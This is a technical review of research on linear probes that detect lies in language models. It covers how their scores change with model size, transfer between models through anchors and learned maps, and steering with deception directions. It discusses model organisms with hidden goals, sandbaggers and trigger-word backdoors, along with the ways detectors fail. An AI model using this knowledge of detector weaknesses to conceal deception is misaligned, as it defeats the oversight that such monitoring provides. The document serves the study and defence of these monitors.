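*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on seven of the same organisms. It distinguishes two kinds of statement that a model believes to be false. A contextual falsehood contradicts clear evidence earlier in the conversation, as when a tool returns an error and the model says that everything worked. A researcher can't identify an introspective falsehood from the transcript alone and needs to know what the model believes. For example, two models could deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them is lying.

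Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the same labels work for every model. The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain such falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues used it to train four types of probe on activations from six layers of each model. The two simpler types use a separate probe for each layer and average the results. The other two combine information across the layers and across the tokens of the last exchange.

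The nine models tested were five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 to 397 billion parameters, three sizes of Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3. On tasks where an AI agent secretly worked towards a second goal, every probe scored far lower on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on the larger ones. Probes also improved with more training data, and on the three largest models their scores had not clearly levelled off at 153,000 examples.

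Part of the small models' disadvantage may come from the way the researchers questioned them. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". Rewording the question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by no more than 0.06 on the Qwen models from 9B up. The smallest model may therefore have had trouble with the question in addition to having a weaker signal.

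Introspective falsehoods showed a similar pattern. In one test, the researchers took exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that pointed to a different answer. The probe classified whether the model's answer after the hint matched its earlier belief. The most complex probe was close to perfect on Qwen models from 9B up, and detection was weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token. In another test, Qwen models and Kimi K3 answered politically sensitive questions about China. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except Qwen3.5-2B. The larger Qwen models gave fewer deceptive answers, but the probes still detected the ones they gave.

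In the exam test, a simple baseline did nearly as well as the probe. It used the probability that the model would admit to having been influenced, without reading its activations, and was also close to perfect for models of 9B parameters and up. By that size, the information was already affecting the model's output, so the probe added little.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their most complex probe, the axial probe, with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared types of organism. The axial probe read each denial with the model's reasoning still in the context, and that reasoning revealed the hidden goal. They also ran a version without the reasoning. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged within each group.

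| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe, reasoning kept | Axial probe, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from the AuditBench designs | about 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Two with a secret belief about gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Maths sandbagger | about 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The last column is an imperfect comparison because its honest examples were denials of goals that the organism didn't have, but it suggests that visible reasoning explains some of the advantage on the gender organisms and none on the AuditBench ones. The axial probe had no advantage on the maths sandbagger.

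Probe design explains much of the remaining gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on the same FIBS data, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Reading more layers and tokens could therefore account for about half to all of the gap between 0.75 and 0.94. The lower estimate uses the layer that did best on the test itself, which a researcher couldn't have identified in advance. Any remainder could come from the training data or the choice of honest examples. The Did-You-Lie results also average over organisms built from two base models, while the axial results use only Qwen 3.6 27B.

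The choice of metric makes the conflict look larger than it is. The newer axial probe ranks lies better, but with the reasoning removed and a cut-off that allowed 2% false positives, it detected a median of only 37% of lies across the seven shared organisms. This equals a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The axial probe also had an easier task, because the researchers set its cut-off using each organism's own honest answers, while Cooney and colleagues used unrelated text.

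The maths sandbagger is the hardest case to explain. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not really believe it has the hidden goal during a conversation that contains no maths. When they had it answer a maths question incorrectly before asking about its goal, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the original test included only denials whose written reasoning had mentioned the goal, so the organism had at least some access to it. The wrong answer may also have raised the AUROC by adding evidence of the behaviour to the transcript, making the lie closer to a contextual one.

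Hollinsworth and colleagues built their own model organism, which gives better evidence that the probe can track a model's current goal. It recommends a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers but behaves normally for free users, and it tells both groups that it has no hidden goal. The system prompts for the two groups differ by only one line. At the same cut-off, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers, which were lies, and 2% of the denials to free users.

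All of these model organisms have 27 billion parameters, so neither study shows whether lies that models are trained to tell are easier to read in larger models. Researchers could test this by training the same hidden belief into models of several sizes from one family and running both probes on each. They would need to repeat the check on unfamiliar tasks at every size, since a small model might learn to deny a belief without acquiring it.

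### One score, several possible mechanisms

Suppose lies and honest replies differ along one feature in a small model. Their average activations are one unit apart, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of about 0.76. In a larger model, the averages are two units apart, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. That could happen in at least three ways. In each pair below, the first number is the difference along the small model's feature, and the second is the difference along a new feature.

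| Difference between lies and honest replies in the larger model | Distance | AUROC | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.92 | The old feature became stronger |
| (1, 1.73) | 2 | 0.92 | The old feature stayed the same and a new one joined it |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.92 | A new feature replaced the old one |

A native probe learns whichever direction separates the examples best, so its score is the same in every row. Only the first row clearly shows the same signal persisting as models get larger.

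A new mechanism need not cause a sudden jump in Wu and Wei's curves, because their errors are averages over thousands of statements. If it took over for one type of fact at a time, the average would still fall smoothly, so the smoothness doesn't establish persistence. Ge and colleagues saw something similar in grammar, where different features took over the same task at different points in training.

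Scores on prompted lies may also improve because more capable models follow an instruction to lie more consistently, which would make the instruction's effect easier to detect. The standard probe learns from contrasting instructions, so it could improve for this reason even if the computation that produces the lie had not changed. This would also fit the probe's weak results on model organisms that had no such instruction.

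A low score on a small model does not show that the mechanism is missing there. Before concluding that a deception signal first appears at 7 billion parameters, researchers should train the smaller models' probes on many more labelled examples and try several follow-up questions. If the smaller models' scores then match the larger model's, the signal was already present in the smaller models.

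## Does a probe trained on one model work on another?

High native scores on two models don't show that the models carry the same signal. A transferred probe is a better test because researchers fix its direction on one model before applying it to the other. In the earlier example, lies were twice as far from honest replies in the larger model, and a native probe scored 0.92 regardless of what caused the extra distance. A probe that reads only the small model's feature scores differently depending on the cause.

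| What happened in the larger model | Native probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| The old feature became stronger | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The old feature stayed the same and a new one joined it | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| A new feature replaced the old one | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The example assumes that researchers can find the small model's feature in the larger model's activations, which have different axes and often a different width. Relative representations are one way to do this without labels from the new model. Probes for trivia answers, unsafe replies and correct maths have mostly kept working on new models when used with this method. There is much less evidence for deception probes, and most of it comes from one study of three small models.

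### Similarity to shared anchors

Suppose model A represents a lie as (4, 3) and an honest reply as (4, −3). A probe that reads the second number can tell them apart. Model B represents the same things rotated by 90 degrees, so every (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The lie is now (−3, 4) and the honest reply is (3, 4). The second number is 4 in both cases, so the same probe can't tell them apart.

Both models are also given two more texts, called anchors. Model A represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and model B as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each reply has the same cosine similarity to each anchor in both models.

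| Reply | Model A | Model B | Cosine with anchor 1 | Cosine with anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Honest | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | 0.8 | −0.6 |

A probe that reads the similarity to anchor 2 therefore works on both models. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced this method. With k anchors, the relative representation of an activation x is

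r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, aₖ))

where aⱼ is the same model's activation on anchor j. The result always has k numbers, whatever the model's width. In one test, the researchers compared two collections of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, whose developers had trained them on different data. A word's original vectors in the two collections had an average cosine of 0.01, but with 300 anchor words, its relative representations had an average cosine of 0.86.

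Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all of a model's activations leaves their cosines unchanged, but shifting them all does not. If model B added (0, 10) to every activation, the cosine with anchor 2 would be 0.99 for the lie and 0.95 for the honest reply, so a probe with a cut-off at 0 would flag both.

Shifts and stretched axes are common in transformers. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, measured their effect in four small language models by taking a sentence's relative representation in one model and finding the nearest one in another. With random anchors and cosine similarity, the nearest representation belonged to the same sentence only 0.3 to 9.9% of the time.

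The researchers then made two changes. They learned anchors that were weighted averages of many texts, and they replaced the cosine with

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here μ is the model's average activation and Σ describes how its activations vary. Subtracting μ removes a shift, and Σ⁻¹ stops a few highly variable directions from dominating. The success rate rose to 82–96%. Finding the exact sentence is harder than transferring one property, but the result shows that transfer can fail because of poor coordinates even if the models are alike.

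### Joining all the layers

A relative representation solves the problem of width but not of depth, since researchers still have to decide which layers to compare. Bakker and Louizos avoid the choice by joining the activations from all L layers into one long vector:

g(x) = (h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x))

They then measure the angle between this vector and the corresponding vector for each anchor:

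R(x) = (angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ)))

For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, but with 300 anchors R(x) has only 300.

The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer. Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the angle. A signal confined to one layer with small activations might therefore barely change the angle. In their tests, though, single-layer probes did not consistently do better.

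### Trivia, safety and maths

The main experiments cover three kinds of task:

- Before a model answers a multiple-choice trivia question, one probe predicts which option it will choose and another predicts which option is correct.
- While a model replies to a possibly harmful request, a probe predicts whether a separate safety model will label the reply unsafe.
- After a model has written 128 tokens of a maths solution, a probe predicts whether the solution will turn out correct.

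The trivia and safety tests used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The maths tests used four models with up to 12 billion. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that had transferred best among the other models, so the choice required no labels from the new one. They report the share of the native probe's advantage over guessing that survived the transfer:

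share kept = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

For maths, this is (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5), or 88%. The native probes in the table also read anchor similarities.

| What the probe predicts | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option the model will choose | At least 0.995 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| The correct option | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| An unsafe reply | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
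| A correct maths solution | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

Transfer depended on the anchors. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, raw probes did no better than chance, while anchored probes averaged 0.940 on the trivia tasks. In a separate test on the safety task, pairing the anchors at random reduced the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.548. The researchers also tried to match anchors across models without knowing the correct pairs, using only the distances between anchors within each model. They recovered 20.7% of the matches, compared with 0.16% by chance, so the models arrange the same texts in partly similar ways.

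Some results differ greatly from the averages. On one safety dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's probe scored 0.829 on Mistral-7B, while Mistral's probe scored 0.429 on Llama. The loss from transfer was also larger at a strict cut-off. When 10% of safe replies were wrongly flagged, native probes caught 82% of the unsafe replies in that dataset and transferred probes caught 63.5%.

### Truth or the model's choice?

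Among the trivia tests, probes transferred worst on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Transferred probes for the correct option had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.891 for native ones. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly. Its native probe was strong, but probes from the other five models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on it. Across all the trivia tests, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately (rank correlation 0.976).

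A transferred "truth" probe may partly be detecting which answer the model chooses, since a probe for that choice transfers almost perfectly. The two are hard to distinguish when a model is usually right. On balanced two-option questions, a perfect detector of the choice would have an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy, which is 0.558 for Llama-3.2-3B. Detecting the choice can't easily explain every result, because transferred probes scored 0.962 on MMLU, another trivia set, where the models were right 87% of the time. The possibility matters for deception because a probe that relied on the model's choice would fail on lies, where the model chooses an answer it believes is false.

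### From 1 billion parameters to 70 billion

Bakker and Louizos also transferred probes for the correct MMLU answer between three sizes of Llama. The diagonal of the table shows how each probe scored on the model it was trained on.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

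The probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the largest model, far higher than on the small model and nearly as high as the probe trained on the largest model (0.960). The labels give the correct answer whether or not the small model encodes it, so the probe could learn a useful direction from weak, noisy activations and then score higher on a model that encodes more of the answers.

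Transfer in the other direction failed. The 70B probe scored 0.505 on the 1B model, compared with 0.682 for a probe trained on the 1B model itself. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes trained on larger models may rely on finer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

For trivia, then, a finding from a small model can hold in one 70 times its size. That is encouraging for research on small models, but these models may be more closely related than most, because Meta made its 1B Llama partly by pruning the 8B version and training the result to imitate larger models.

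### When only the transferred probe fails

The clearest failure is the GPT-OSS-20B result mentioned earlier, where transferred maths probes had an AUROC of 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a native probe. Doubling the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 examples made almost no difference, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause.

The native probe used the same kind of anchor similarities as the transferred probes, so converting the activations hadn't destroyed the information about correctness. Instead, correctness related to the anchors differently in the two models. For example, correct solutions might lie closer than incorrect ones to anchor 1 in the original model, but closer to anchor 2 in GPT-OSS. A probe that relied on anchor 1 would then fail, while a retrained probe could work as well as before.

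Anchors did work on GPT-OSS for trivia, where probes for the correct option transferred to it with an AUROC of 0.944. So a property can stay readable in a new model but be organised differently, even if the model organises other properties in a familiar way.

The cause is unclear. GPT-OSS was the only new model in this maths test and the only mixture-of-experts model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its architecture from those of its training. The maths activations may also have shifted in a way that distorts angles. Researchers could check this with the whitened similarity that Svendsen and colleagues use.

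### Models with a common ancestor

Transfer should be easier between versions of one model, though Duan found that raw probes often failed after fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of that experiment with anchors. They trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the model on refusals. AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.081 for raw probes and by at most 0.012 for probes that combined six layers. On the 3B model, it fell by 0.080 to 0.098 for raw probes and by 0.033 to 0.042 for anchored ones.

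The anchored probes kept using the original model's activations on the anchors, and recomputing these after each update did not consistently help. Recomputing them would probably be necessary over longer training. For example, most features in Pythia changed direction sharply around step 1,000, so activations saved before then would no longer match those from later checkpoints.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, scored individual attention heads by how well a probe on each head's output could distinguish answers supported by a given text or image from hallucinated ones. Scores for base models correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with scores for versions that developers had extended to handle images. The correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.64 when the researchers used different data for each version of Vicuna-7B. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, the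 correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08.

The high correlations suggest that fine-tuning leaves these heads largely in place. The low correlations are less informative. Renumbering the heads in a layer wouldn't change a model's output, so Vicuna and Mistral could have equivalent heads under different numbers.

### A transfer test on lies

None of these experiments involves deception, because a model that gets a maths problem wrong isn't lying and an unsafe reply can be honest. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested lies directly, using 24 facts from geography, science and history and three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). For the honest examples, each model answered a direct question. For the lies, it received a roleplay prompt with instructions to treat a fact as false.

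Nyoma took activations from 65% of the way through each model and described each one by its cosine similarity to 48 neutral anchor prompts. Nyoma then standardised these similarities within each model to reduce differences in average and scale between models. A probe trained on one model then classified the lies and honest answers of another. Across the six possible transfers, AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

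A harder test changed both the model and the kind of prompt. Some probes were trained on roleplay and tested on lies from a bluffing game, in which the model tried to make the user believe something false. Others were trained on the bluffing game and tested on roleplay. The mean AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.873 when only the kind of prompt changed.

The roleplay prompts were longer than the direct questions, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, scoring 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. The Qwen probe's score on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means it ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved because the padding had an unusually large effect on that model's activations. The original transfer may have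 depended on prompt length, or the filler may have disrupted the test.

The lies are also a narrow sample, because all of them came from prompts that told or encouraged the model to say something false. A probe for instructed lies can detect spontaneous ones well at one layer and poorly at another. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, probes trained on the prompts were 50% accurate at layers 20 and 25 but 87% accurate at layer 35. *Rift* reads only one layer, so its conclusion could be very different at another.

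### Did the probe learn the wording?

Both models in a transfer test usually receive the same text, so anything a probe learns about the wording can transfer too. In *Rift*, a program that looked for the opening of the roleplay prompt could separate the lies from the honest answers equally well on every model, without reading any activations. Nyoma acknowledges that the shared template may explain why probes transferred perfectly between subjects within Qwen2.5-1.5B. Those probes had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer, which we would expect if they were detecting a difference in the prompts.

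The probe may be detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. Changing from roleplay to bluffing makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because both formats set up a game and ask for a falsehood.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a text-only classifier as a baseline, trained on the same examples as the probe and tested on the same new data without retraining. The classifier's score is the "transfer floor", which the probe has to beat. Garg applied this baseline to published probes for true and false statements in Llama-2-13B and 70B. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, both probes reached 97% accuracy, compared with 49% for the text-only classifier.

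After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the 13B probe judged statements with "smaller" correctly only 7% of the time, and the 70B probe 55%. The 13B probe probably learned to treat a large first number as a sign that the statement is true. That cue is misleading for statements with "smaller", on which the text-only classifier scored 0%. The 13B probe's low score is therefore weak evidence that the smaller model represents truth backwards for these statements.

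The text-only classifier in *Rift* should be tested on the same change of format as the probe. If it also reached 0.821, the probe's score would not be evidence of a shared deception signal.

### A signature that needs no anchors

*Rift* also uses a measure that researchers can compare between models without matching their axes. "Residual rank" describes how varied the activations are over a whole prompt and answer. The calculation arranges one layer's activations in a table with a row for each token and finds its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the table lies along its main directions. Then

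residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σᵢ)

If the eight largest values add up to 90 and the rest to 10, the residual rank is 0.1. Nyoma interprets a high residual rank as a sign that the model's output conflicts with the information it encodes internally.

To test this, Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer truthfully unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and a second to give the same wrong answers without a trigger. The residual rank of the triggered lies was 2.1 to 2.3 times that of the second model's wrong answers. But the trigger made the prompts longer, and the number of singular values can't exceed the number of tokens. Without the trigger, the first model's truthful answers scored 0.076 in the smaller GPT-2, almost the same as the second model's wrong answers at 0.077. The trigger itself may therefore explain much of the difference.

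In Qwen2.5-1.5B, padding the honest prompts reduced the ratio of lie scores to honest scores from 1.49 to 1.33, although every lie still scored higher than its honest version. The padding repeated the word "Note:", which adds length but less variety than a real instruction. A better comparison would use equally varied instructions that don't ask for a lie.

### The failed steering test

Nyoma also tested whether the direction between lies and honest answers affected what Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote. Adding the direction produced plausible false answers to 0 of 8 questions at every layer and strength tested. The correct word disappeared from all eight answers, which at first looked like success, but the replacements included "Harmony" for a question whose answer was Mercury and "Snowfall" for one about Everest. Subtracting the direction from lies restored none of the eight true answers.

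Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be read but can't be switched on or off with a direction. However, the lies came from a prompt about a fiction game, and steering produced text in the style of fiction, so the direction may have represented the game more than the lie. The test used eight facts and one model, which is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Did the detector recognise the model?

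A detector tested on replies from several models can also score well by identifying which model wrote each reply. Suppose 90 of 100 lies come from model A, and 90 of 100 honest replies come from model B. A detector that flags everything from model A catches 90% of the lies with 10% false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.9. On model A alone, it flags every reply, so its AUROC is 0.5.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports this problem in detectors for sandbagging. The detectors read text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a model wrote. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive replies when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest replies came from the same model. They could also tell two models apart when both were honest.

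The deception may still have been detectable. Another method that checked whether a model behaved consistently in different contexts caught 67% of it at a 5% false-positive rate. Lin and colleagues also found that a trusted model used as a monitor confused wrong answers with suspicious ones.

These detectors did not read activations, but a probe could make the same mistake, especially when the lies come from a fine-tuned model organism and the honest replies from the original model. The probe may then learn to recognise the fine-tuning. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) cites an experiment in which Agarwal and Agarwal found a weak signal in a fine-tuned sandbagger. Without a matched honest model, they couldn't tell whether the signal came from the sandbagging or the fine-tuning. *Rift*'s transfer tests avoid this problem because each model supplies both lies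 and honest answers.

### Controls for a deception transfer test

Each of these problems suggests a comparison to run alongside the transferred probe.

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| A native probe that reads the same anchor similarities | Whether the new model has a readable signal in these coordinates |
| A text-only classifier with the same training and test examples | Whether wording is enough to explain the score |
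| Two honest models, or an honest model with similar fine-tuning | Whether the probe recognises a model instead of a lie |
| Honest mistakes | Whether the probe detects wrong answers |
| Honest replies to equally long and complex instructions | Whether the probe detects the prompt's length or structure |
| Randomly paired anchors | Whether the result depends on matching the two models |
| A probe for some other property, using the same anchors | Whether the coordinates work for this pair of models |

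Researchers should also try several source models and test transfer in both directions, since a safety probe worked when moved from Llama to Mistral but failed from Mistral to Llama. The anchors don't need labels, but they should resemble the test conversations. When Bakker and Louizos moved safety probes to both a new model and a new dataset, the AUROC was 0.796 in one direction and 0.651 in the other, where the new examples lay farther from the anchors.

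### What success and failure would mean

If a deception probe transfers and passes these checks, the two models organise some information about lying in a similar way. The new model may not use that information, which steering can test. It may also have other deception signals that the probe doesn't detect. This could explain the second row of the opening table, where the transferred probe scored 0.76 and the native one 0.92, but imperfectly matched coordinates could produce the same gap. Transferring a probe for a property that both models probably share, such as which option they will choose, shows how much loss to expect from the coordinates alone.

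A failed transfer means little unless a probe trained on the target model itself succeeds. Even then, researchers should try other anchors, a whitened similarity measure and perhaps a learned map between the models before concluding that the organisation of the representations has changed.

Training a probe on a small model and testing it on a larger one is the most useful transfer for studying scale. The Llama results show that a probe can fail on a smaller model simply because that model knows less. If the small model's probe failed on a larger model that knows the answers, while a probe trained on the larger model succeeded, that would be stronger evidence that the signal had changed with size.

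## Does a signal found in two models play the same role in both?

A deception probe could transfer from a small model to a large one even if the signal had no effect on the large model's answers. Steering is a stronger test. Researchers find a direction that changes the small model's behaviour, translate it into the large model's activation space, add it there, and check whether the large model's behaviour changes in the same way. This has worked for the language of a model's replies and for the length of its reasoning, in one case from 1.7 billion parameters to 235 billion. The evidence that it works for anything close to deception is much weaker.

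### The best probe can be a poor steering direction

Even within one model, the direction that best detects a property may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose lying raises two of the numbers in an activation by 1 each. Apart from this shift, the first number has a variance of 1, and the second has a variance of 9 because it also depends on the topic. The best linear probe divides each number's shift by its variance, which gives (1, 0.11), so it relies mostly on the first number. If the variation is normal and independent, the probe's AUROC is about 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the plain difference between the averages, (1, 1). But if the model's later layers mainly use the second number, the probe's direction is a bad choice for steering, because at equal length it moves that number less than a sixth as far as (1, 1) does.

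Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the difference between the averages for true and false answers, and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as a probe does, while a very large λ leaves only the direction of Δ. To compare the directions fairly, they chose steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

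The best truthfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but steering with a direction at or near the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with Δ did. In Gemma, Δ steered the model even though its AUROC as a probe was only 0.60.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same split for deception in Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression detected it best, and the difference between averages steered it best. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. They measured steering by the model's own answer to a question about the behaviour and by another model's judgement of its replies, and the two measures sometimes contradicted each other.

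Some deception directions affect behaviour within a single model. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), adding an honesty direction to an AI agent's activations raised the share of honest outcomes from 50.0% to 71.6%. However, only 35 of the 48 runs that had been honest without steering stayed honest with it, so steering may sometimes reduce honesty, or outcomes may vary from run to run. By contrast, the direction that Nyoma found in Qwen2.5-1.5B could be read, but steering with it did not change the model's behaviour. Such a direction can't be used in a transfer test because it has no effect in the first model to reproduce in the second.

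### Translating a direction

Researchers translate directions with a learned map. They run both models on the same text and record pairs of activations, a from the small model and b from the large one. They then fit a matrix U and a constant u so that

b ≈ Ua + u

Ridge regression finds the U and u that minimise

Σ ‖b − Ua − u‖² + α‖U‖²

The second term penalises large entries in the matrix, which makes it harder for the map to fit accidents of the sample.

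To translate a steering direction d, researchers multiply it by U. The constant drops out because steering adds a difference:

(U(a + d) + u) − (Ua + u) = Ud

Probes need a different rule. A probe w scores the small model's activations as w·a. To use it on the large model, researchers fit a second map in the other direction, a ≈ Db + v, and substitute it into the score:

w·a ≈ w·(Db + v) = (Dᵀw)·b + constant

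A steering direction d becomes Ud, and a probe w becomes Dᵀw. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule on probes, the probes they transferred to Gemma kept at most 17% of their advantage over guessing. With the correct probe rule, they kept 86 to 91%.

Steering strength also has to suit the new model. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama and 40,000 in Gemma, so steering strong enough to transform Llama's behavior could have no noticeable effect on Gemma's. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) recalibrated the strength for each model's activations after a pilot experiment had negligible or inconsistent effects across architectures.

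### How a map can create a match

A map from 2,048 numbers to 4,096 has more than 8 million adjustable entries. If researchers fitted it without a penalty to 2,000 pairs of activations, it could usually reproduce all of them exactly, even if the two models had nothing in common. It would then fail on new text, so researchers use many more pairs and test the map on text they did not use to fit it.

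The text used to fit the map also matters, as it does for a crosscoder. If it contains many instructed lies, the map may learn to turn a small model's feature for instructions to pretend into a large model's feature for intending to mislead. Steering the large model would then succeed because the map had found the large model's own deception feature. Fitting the map on text unrelated to deception reduces this risk, but the map may then fit deceptive text poorly. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, fitted on Wikipedia sentences, explained 48 to 70% of the variation in the target model's activations on similar text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

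A linear map from a 2,048-dimensional model to a 4,096-dimensional one also can't cover the larger model's whole activation space, because the directions it produces span at most 2,048 dimensions. If the larger model has a new deception mechanism in the remaining dimensions, no direction translated from the smaller model can point to it.

Several controls help to show where an effect comes from:

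- Random directions, sent through the same map, show whether any push of that size would change the behaviour.
- Directions built from shuffled labels keep the general pattern of the activations but lose the connection to the behaviour.
- A direction found in the large model itself shows how large an effect to expect.
- A map that can only rotate activations is less flexible, so it has less opportunity to create a match.

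Sadeghi and Becker also tried transferring probes with a rotation-only map, which worked about as well as the ridge map in 10 of 12 cases. The ridge map's greater flexibility therefore probably doesn't explain most of their probe transfer. They did not test the rotation-only map for steering.

### Small models as a guide to larger ones

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. As a first check, they ran text through the early layers of the small model, used the map to translate the activations, and finished the computation in the large model. In GPT-2, the combined model predicted text almost exactly as well as the small model alone. In Gemma 2, where the small model had 2 billion parameters and the large one 9 billion, the combined model did worse than either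 model alone.

A direction that made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma reply in another language often did the same in the 9-billion-parameter one, but the results fell into two groups, with some languages transferring well and others hardly at all. Instructions about the format of a reply transferred less well. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also steered the larger Gemma with directions from the smaller one, for example to make it write about dogs. They acknowledge that several maps from one model to the other may fit equally well when the source model is narrower than the target. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred safety interventions between models in a similar way.

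Chen and colleagues also examined which SAE latents transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Latents for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Latents for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings. Deception features presumably concern meaning, so the results for sentence structure are weak evidence of whether they would transfer.

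A latent can keep its old role and gain another when it is transferred to a different model. In GPT-2 small, one latent switched off an attention head by making the head attend to the start of the text. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a head this way, but it also switched another head on. A test for only the original effect would have missed this difference.

### From 1.7 billion parameters to 235 billion

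*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest jump in model size. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words like "Wait" to check their work. Vitenko used a natural language autoencoder to build a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that reduced these checks, then translated it into three larger Qwen3 models. On 400 maths questions, the direction shortened the output by 30% in the original model and by 32%, 30% and 35% in the models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Random directions translated in the same way made the output 3.5 to 7.2% longer.

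The side effects were also similar. On competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size.

Vitenko fitted the maps partly on the models' own reasoning, including the paragraph breaks where checks begin. The maps may therefore have learned to match the two models' doubt signals directly, and random directions don't test for this. Vitenko also rebuilt the direction from the 8-billion-parameter model's own activations and got nearly the same direction (cosine 0.958), but the rebuilding used the same kind of learned maps and the same autoencoder, so it is not independent confirmation. A better comparison uses a simpler direction, the average difference between activations before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait". This direction saved 26.7% of the output when built in the 8-billion-parameter model and 22.0% when translated from the small model.

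The small model's autoencoder transferred much less well. It recovered 63.2% of the variation in its own model's activations, but only 33.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 38.6% in the 30-billion-parameter one. Most of the loss came from the step that puts the activations into words. Without that step, the maps recovered 58.4% and 68.6%.

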